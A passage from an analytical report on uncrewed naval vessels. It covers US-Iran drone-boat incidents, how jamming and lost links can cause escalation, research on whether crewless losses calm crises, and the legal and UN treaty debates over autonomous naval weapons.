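Some vessels don't fit either class. In September 2026 the US military said it had destroyed two small Iranian boats that were trying to steal a Saildrone, a crewless surveillance craft about 25 feet long. Toropin (2026) noted in *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* that Iranian state media had reported an attack on two fishing boats the day before, with several fishermen missing. If these were the same boats, both descriptions could be accurate, since a fishing boat can tow away a drone. Software that recognises hulls could correctly label such a boat as a fishing vessel, but an operator couldn't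 tell from the label what its crew intended.

### Jamming, deception and lost links

An opponent can make all of these errors more likely. Jamming drowns out a radio or satellite signal with noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one, so that a boat miscalculates its position. Ships also broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System, which a crew can switch off or use to transmit false details.

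Small navigation errors build up quickly. A boat travelling at 20 knots with its heading off by five degrees will be about 1.7 nautical miles to one side of its course after an hour. If it was patrolling a mile outside another country's territorial waters, it may now be inside them without anyone having decided to send it there.

A boat that loses its communications link can be programmed to stop, continue or return home, but each option has a drawback. If it stops, it can drift into traffic or be towed away. If it continues, it may sail into a situation its operators would have avoided. If it returns home, an opponent can predict its course, and if jamming triggers the return, the opponent can clear an area of boats without firing.

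Iran says it exploited such a failure. On 5 December 2026 its Revolutionary Guard announced that it had trapped and captured an American sea drone in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *IRGC Navy says trapped and captured US sea drone* (2026). A day later the Guard identified the vessel as a Corsair type worth more than $1.5 million, according to Press TV's *‘Intelligence superiority’* (2026). Tehran says the boat was helping to rescue the F-16 pilot when it lost satellite communications (RT en Español's *Irán exhibe el dron naval de EE.UU. interceptado en Ormuz* (2026)).

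This version comes from Iran, through Iranian and Russian state media, and Iran's earlier claims have a mixed record. FOX 9's *US calls Iran’s claim to have struck an unmanned vessel* (2026) reported that CENTCOM called a September claim that Iran had struck a crewless American vessel "a total lie". An American official also denied that an Iranian video showed a burning Saildrone (Barrett, *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*, 2026). But CENTCOM conceded that it had lost an underwater drone that month, which it said had malfunctioned during a survey.

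### From a close approach to an exchange of fire

Accidents become dangerous when the other side thinks they were deliberate. Suppose a crewless American boat is following an Iranian patrol ship, and the ship's captain wants it to move away. He can radio the boat, but its operator may be hundreds of miles away and busy with other boats.

The boat then turns sharply towards the ship to avoid a fishing net. If it had a crew, someone aboard could explain the turn, and the Iranian lookouts could see whether anyone was at the guns. But the lookouts see only a hull, and since the attack on Bandar Abbas they know that a Corsair can be used as a bomb. At 35 knots, the boat would cover one nautical mile in 103 seconds.

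The captain fires, or sends men to seize the boat. If other American boats nearby are allowed to defend themselves unless a supervisor objects, they may fire back within seconds. Leaders in both capitals would learn of the exchange of fire before anyone had examined the logs and found the fishing net. No commander would have chosen to start a fight, and each side would have seen everything it did after the turn as self-defence.

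Real seizures have usually gone more slowly. On 29 August 2022, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship began towing a US Navy Saildrone in the Persian Gulf. The Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the drone after about four hours. Days later, an Iranian frigate took two more Saildrones aboard in the Red Sea. Two American destroyers went to the scene, and the Iranians returned the drones the next day. Neither side fired in either incident. The Navy said the returned drones were missing their cameras, and Iran said the drones had been a hazard to shipping.

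The drones in 2022 were slow and unarmed, and sailors on both sides had hours to talk by radio. They would not have that much time with a fast, armed boat. If sailors tried to tie a rope to one, it would be unclear whether the Pentagon's self-defence exemption applied.

The attempted theft in September 2026 ended with two boats destroyed. The drone was again a Saildrone, whose technology the military has long described as commercially available and not sensitive. But by then the two countries had been at war for more than six months. The outcome seems to depend less on the value of a crewless vessel than on relations between the countries involved.

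### Do crewless losses calm a crisis?

Many people expect uncrewed vessels to make escalation less likely, because a government that has lost only a machine has no deaths to avenge. The best experimental evidence comes from Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT. In *Wargame of Drones*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in 2022, he put national security professionals through crisis scenarios that differed only in whether the other side had shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who had lost a drone responded with more restraint. He then checked the result with a survey experiment and historical cases.

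His design is stronger than a normal wargame because it isolates the effect of the crew. But the players knew that no real lives or careers were at stake, and a game lasting a few hours cannot reproduce weeks of public anger.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost well over $100 million. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes, then called them off. He said an attack that might kill 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone, and that a person aboard would have made a big difference.

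*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had widespread autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their forces to signal resolve, even though greater autonomy made accidents more likely. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than crewless ones.

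RAND ran one game without a matching version in which people made all the decisions, so it shows how such escalation could happen but not how often. It doesn't contradict Lin-Greenberg, who varied whether anyone was aboard, because in the RAND game machines also helped decide how to respond. Together, the two studies suggest that losing an uncrewed boat is fairly unlikely to cause escalation as long as people decide the response.

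The main objection to the calming effect is that crewless boats also make leaders bolder. A navy may send a crewless boat where it would never send sailors, and an opponent may seize a crewless boat when it would not dare to board a crewed one. Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this, but argues in his 2025 book *The Remote Revolution* that while drones make military operations more frequent, they make each one less likely to grow into a wider conflict.

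Removing crews could make each incident less likely to escalate but incidents more frequent, so the total risk could rise or fall. Suppose crewed patrols produce 10 incidents a year, each with a 4% chance of serious escalation, for an expected 0.4 escalations a year. If crewless patrols halve the chance to 2% but produce 30 incidents, the expected number rises to 0.6. With 15 incidents, it falls to 0.3. Nobody has reliable figures for how often incidents at sea would happen or how likely they would be to escalate.

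The events of September 2026 offer some support to both sides. When Iran captured the underwater drone, Iranian state media called it one of the "most modern" submarines (Kalra, 2026, *U.S. Central Command Says American Drone Captured by Iran 'Malfunctioned'*). CENTCOM played down the loss, as a government does when it wants a loss to be forgotten, and said the drone was an older model without sensitive data. But a week later, American forces used lethal force to keep a cheap surveillance craft.

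Findings about aircraft apply only partly to ships. An aircraft is usually shot down in a moment, but a boat can be boarded, towed and put on display. This gives diplomats more time, but it also gives both navies time to send crewed ships. The drones in the aircraft studies were also mostly under remote control, so a hostile act by one implied a human decision. If an autonomous boat does something hostile, the opponent has to guess whether a human chose it.

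A vessel's size also affects the risk of escalation. Losing a Corsair may be like losing a small drone, but a Marauder loaded with missiles would be closer to a warship, and its owner might fight hard to keep the weapons from an enemy. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly as having a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline. Governments disagree about whether a vessel with nobody aboard can qualify, and therefore whether seizing one is equivalent to seizing a warship.

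### An agreement on autonomous incidents

As a remedy, Horowitz and Scharre suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the one that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after a series of dangerous encounters between their navies. They made the proposal in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, before Horowitz joined the Pentagon.

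The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how American and Soviet naval ships behaved near each other, but did not limit how many ships or weapons either side could have. Ships shadowing the other navy had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and they had to use agreed signals to announce manoeuvres. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents and complaints.

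An autonomous version would aim to make crewless craft more predictable and to reduce doubt about whether a person had intended a given move. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that countries could mark their autonomous systems and keep them out of certain areas. For boats like Saronic's, negotiators might agree on a minimum distance from crewed warships, a light that shows when a boat has lost its link, and a channel for one navy to quickly tell another that a boat has malfunctioned.

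Software could make some of these rules easier to follow than they were in 1972. A navy can program its boats to keep a minimum distance from other ships, instead of relying on every young captain not to show off. The rule would then hold as long as the sensors worked and nobody had spoofed the boat's position.

Other parts would be harder. If everyone knows that a boat stops when it loses its link, a thief could jam the link and tow the boat away. A government could also deliberately provoke an opponent and blame a software fault. The opponent would want to see the boat's logs, but few navies would hand them over because they would reveal how the boat detects and identifies ships.

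The 1972 agreement also depended on two hostile governments that were not fighting each other and both wanted to avoid an accidental war. That describes the United States and China better than the United States and Iran in 2026.

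## The case for international limits and the replies to it

An incidents agreement would regulate how crewless boats behave near other ships, but it would leave each navy free to let software choose what to attack. Critics of autonomous weapons want a treaty to limit that freedom. They include the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, as well as Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

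The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch criticize a type of weapon, not Saronic in particular. Human Rights Watch made its main arguments in 2012 and 2015, and the Red Cross published its position in 2021, all before Saronic existed. Human Rights Watch discussed one naval weapon, the Phalanx gun, as a forerunner of autonomous weapons. Whether an objection applies to a Saronic boat depends on how a navy arms and uses it.

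### The critics' objections

The moral objection is that software should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. In October 2023 the president of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes.

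Older weapons also kill without understanding what it means to kill. A contact mine kills whoever hits it. Critics of autonomous weapons can reply only that a person chose to lay the mine, but a person also chooses to launch an autonomous boat. Their objection that a machine can't understand killing therefore depends on how much that person knew about who would be killed.

Human Rights Watch also argues that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a machine's errors. If an autonomous boat sinks a ferry by mistake, the programmer did not intend it and the commander may have been unable to foresee it. American law shields defence contractors from many civil suits. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told UN negotiators in March that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

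The state that sent the boat would still be responsible under international law, and a commander who knowingly used an unreliable weapon could face prosecution. Human control doesn't guarantee accountability. People made every decision aboard the USS Vincennes, yet no court convicted anyone for shooting down the airliner. Software could still make accountability harder by spreading responsibility among engineers, testers, commanders and operators.

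Another objection is that software may fail to tell civilians from combatants or to recognise surrender. A ship's crew may surrender by lowering the flag, stopping the engines or taking to lifeboats, but a ship may also stop because it is damaged. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on a Kuwaiti island waved white cloths at a drone from the battleship USS Wisconsin. Sailors watching the video understood the signal, but an autonomous boat would need software that could recognise it.

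Human Rights Watch also warns that leaders will find it easier to start a war if they risk fewer of their own troops. The evidence on incidents involving crewless craft is mixed. The objection applies equally to remotely controlled boats, so a treaty about who selects targets would do little to address it.

### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require an operator to understand the weapon and its surroundings, and to have enough time and information to make a real choice. Many also require that someone be able to stop the attack.

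The Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is more flexible than meaningful human control. Suppose an operator responsible for 13 boats approves a software label after a two-second glance. Most advocates of meaningful control would say this fails their test even though a person gave the approval. The Pentagon's reviewers could accept it if they considered that level of judgment appropriate.

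The standards can also differ when nobody approves the individual target. If a weapon hunts for one class of warship in a closed area for two hours, the commander's judgment before launch may satisfy the Pentagon. Some advocates of meaningful control would accept such tight limits, while others want a person to approve each target.

American diplomats argued in 2018 that weapons should carry out their commanders' intentions, and that manual control is not always the best way to achieve this. BAE's test of the Omani boat supports their argument for aiming weapons, but not for choosing targets.

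### The Red Cross limits on an armed patrol boat

The Red Cross proposes two tiers of rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. The second would limit all other autonomous weapons. The table applies those limits to a patrol boat whose software may select targets.

| Limit | What it could mean for the boat |
|---|---|
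| Targets | It may attack objects that are military by nature, such as a frigate, but not a fishing boat that the enemy uses to carry weapons |
| Duration | Its permission to select targets lasts two hours, not the whole 30-day patrol |
| Area and scale | It may attack only inside a small area, and only a set number of times |
| Situation | It may select targets only where no civilians are present, which excludes a busy shipping lane |
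| Supervision | An operator can watch it and switch off its weapons in time |

The limit on duration reduces the expected number of mistakes. Suppose a merchant ship passes every ten minutes and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a warship. The boat would meet 12 merchant ships in two hours, with an expected 0.012 mistakes, compared with 4,320 ships and 4.3 mistakes in 30 days. The Pentagon also requires limits on time and area, but it lets commanders choose them.

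The ban on targeting people is less strict at sea because a warship counts as an object. The Red Cross rules could allow an autonomous attack on a frigate with 200 sailors aboard, but would forbid software from targeting a single fighter on a beach. This distinction fits poorly with the moral objection, since both attacks kill people. The practical argument for the distinction is that a warship is easier to identify than a fighter and is almost always a lawful target in war.

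### What is different at sea

The case for autonomous attack is stronger in the middle of an ocean than in a city, because there may be no civilians within 50 miles of an enemy fleet and warships have distinctive hulls and radar signals. The case is much weaker in the Strait of Hormuz, where tankers, fishing boats and naval speedboats share narrow waters.

A navy can warn civilian ships to stay out of a declared zone, as Britain did around the Falkland Islands in 1982. But the San Remo Manual, a 1994 guide to naval law by a group of experts, says that such a zone does not remove a navy's duties towards ships inside it, so a neutral tanker does not become a target by straying in.

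The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the warring sides to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for survivors. The Corsair off Oman showed that a small crewless boat can pick up two people. If it sank a patrol boat, 20 survivors at 180 pounds each would weigh about 3,600 pounds, well over its 1,000-pound payload. It could report their position if it had a radio link, or drop a raft if it carried one. A boat that destroys itself on its target can do neither, so a commander would have to plan for another vessel or aircraft to help.

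Whether a crewless ship counts as a warship also affects its right to attack. Governments abolished privateering in 1856, and naval law has since reserved attacks on enemy shipping largely for warships. If a Marauder does not qualify as a warship, its use of missiles could be open to legal challenge even if a person chose every target. Supporters of crewless warships reply that a ship can qualify with its commander and crew ashore. A small explosive boat is easier to classify as a weapon, like a torpedo, than a 180-foot ship that sails alone for weeks.

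### The 1907 rules on naval mines

Governments have limited unattended naval weapons before. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid contact mines. Many broke loose and killed Chinese fishermen and merchant sailors, even after the fighting ended. In 1907 governments agreed on Hague Convention VIII, which covers mines that explode automatically on contact.

The convention bans floating mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose. Navies must also take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and announce danger zones as soon as military needs allow. A similar rule for an autonomous boat could require its weapons to switch off within an hour of the boat losing contact with its operator.

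The rules did little to restrain navies in the First World War. They applied only if every country in the war had joined, and Russia had not. They also banned mining an enemy's coast only if the "sole object" was to stop commercial shipping, so a navy could escape the ban by naming a second purpose. Germany mined open waters in August 1914, and in 1918 the United States and Britain laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway. Later magnetic and acoustic mines exploded without contact, so the convention's wording did not cover them.

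The principles had more effect in court. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn of mines that had killed more than 40 British sailors in the Corfu Channel. In 1986 it found that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaraguan waters without warning shipping. Countries might likewise ignore a treaty on autonomous boats in a major war, but judges could use it afterwards. To be more effective, the treaty would need to avoid exceptions for military need and, since the technology will change, define weapons by what they do.

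### Replies from navies and governments

Crewless boats can keep sailors out of danger. An American destroyer has about 300 people aboard, and a navy can send a Corsair near enemy missiles instead. Critics answer that the Red Cross proposal would still allow this, because an operator can choose targets safely from shore. But if a fleet relies on armed boats to protect its crewed ships, a ban on autonomous attacks could get sailors killed if the radio links fail.

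Supporters also point to China's shipbuilding capacity, which US naval intelligence estimated in 2023 to be more than 200 times that of the United States. Most of that capacity is used to build merchant ships, but in a long war China could use it to replace lost warships. The United States hopes to offset this with large numbers of cheap vessels. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, its Pacific commander, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion. With so many vessels, there may be too few operators to approve every attack.

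Critics can answer that using large numbers of boats does not require software to choose the targets. A commander could designate an invasion fleet and send hundreds of boats against it, and the boats would still count as semi-autonomous under Pentagon policy. A race without limits might also favour China, since it can build more boats. But a treaty would help the United States only if China joined and complied.

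Radio links are the hardest problem for the critics. If boats may fight only under live supervision, an enemy can stop them from fighting by jamming the links. A less strict treaty could let boats finish attacks that a person had ordered but forbid them to hunt new targets. That would still take away a useful capability, but it would also keep boats from hunting new targets after a ceasefire. Without such a rule, if a boat began a 30-day mission without contact and the two sides agreed a ceasefire on the third day, it could go on attacking for 27 days because nobody could recall it.

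Some governments say existing law is enough. It already requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria answered that without clearer rules, countries would adopt conflicting interpretations. Both sides accept that the law applies, but they differ on whether it specifies how much a person must know and control before an attack.

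A limit on software is also difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missile tubes, but two Corsairs may look identical even if only one needs human approval to fire, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. Supporters of limits can point to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which countries have largely observed without inspections. But navies had less to gain from blinding lasers than from autonomous boats.

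In 1907 a navy could recover an enemy mine and check whether it disarmed itself, but a navy that captured an autonomous boat today could learn only what software it was carrying that day. Records of each attack, like those the Senate's draft law would require, could help investigators if a government released them.

### Where the UN talks stand

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, its expert group agreed on a non-binding text that sets out elements for a future instrument.

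The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said during the final session that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. A boat with an autonomous mode could therefore meet the definition even if its operators normally approve every attack. Intended use may matter more under the Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

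The chair, like the Pentagon, counted a weapon as autonomous if its software picks targets from a general class rather than from a particular group that people have chosen. Turkey stated for the record its understanding that a boat may still navigate and protect itself autonomously within limits a person has authorised.

The agreement came after American and Russian diplomats forced the late removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They also forced out requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for attention to ethics, according to a summary of the same report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). Austria complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

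The United States praised the result and called the definition and the passages on human judgment major advances. It also said negotiators needed more time to settle when countries should review modified weapons, a gap that France listed too. The timing of these reviews is one of the most important open questions for a company that updates its software daily.

Support for new rules is much wider in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, though Assembly resolutions on the subject do not create binding limits. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a resolution the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons. The United States voted against it after supporting the 2023 and 2024 resolutions. By the end of October 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states behind an Assembly resolution on the subject in *163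 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The weapons convention's members met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference. Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres asked them for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

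The members agreed to develop an instrument by consensus over the next two years but did not decide whether it will be binding. The text uses "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate", the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account, attributes the final objections to Russia, which reportedly also refused the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". That phrase had been removed by 3:30 on the last morning.

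Some observers now want talks outside the convention, which is how countries negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and several European countries that fear a Russian attack have since left. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything Russia or the United States would accept in Geneva, but it would not bind the US Navy unless the United States joined.
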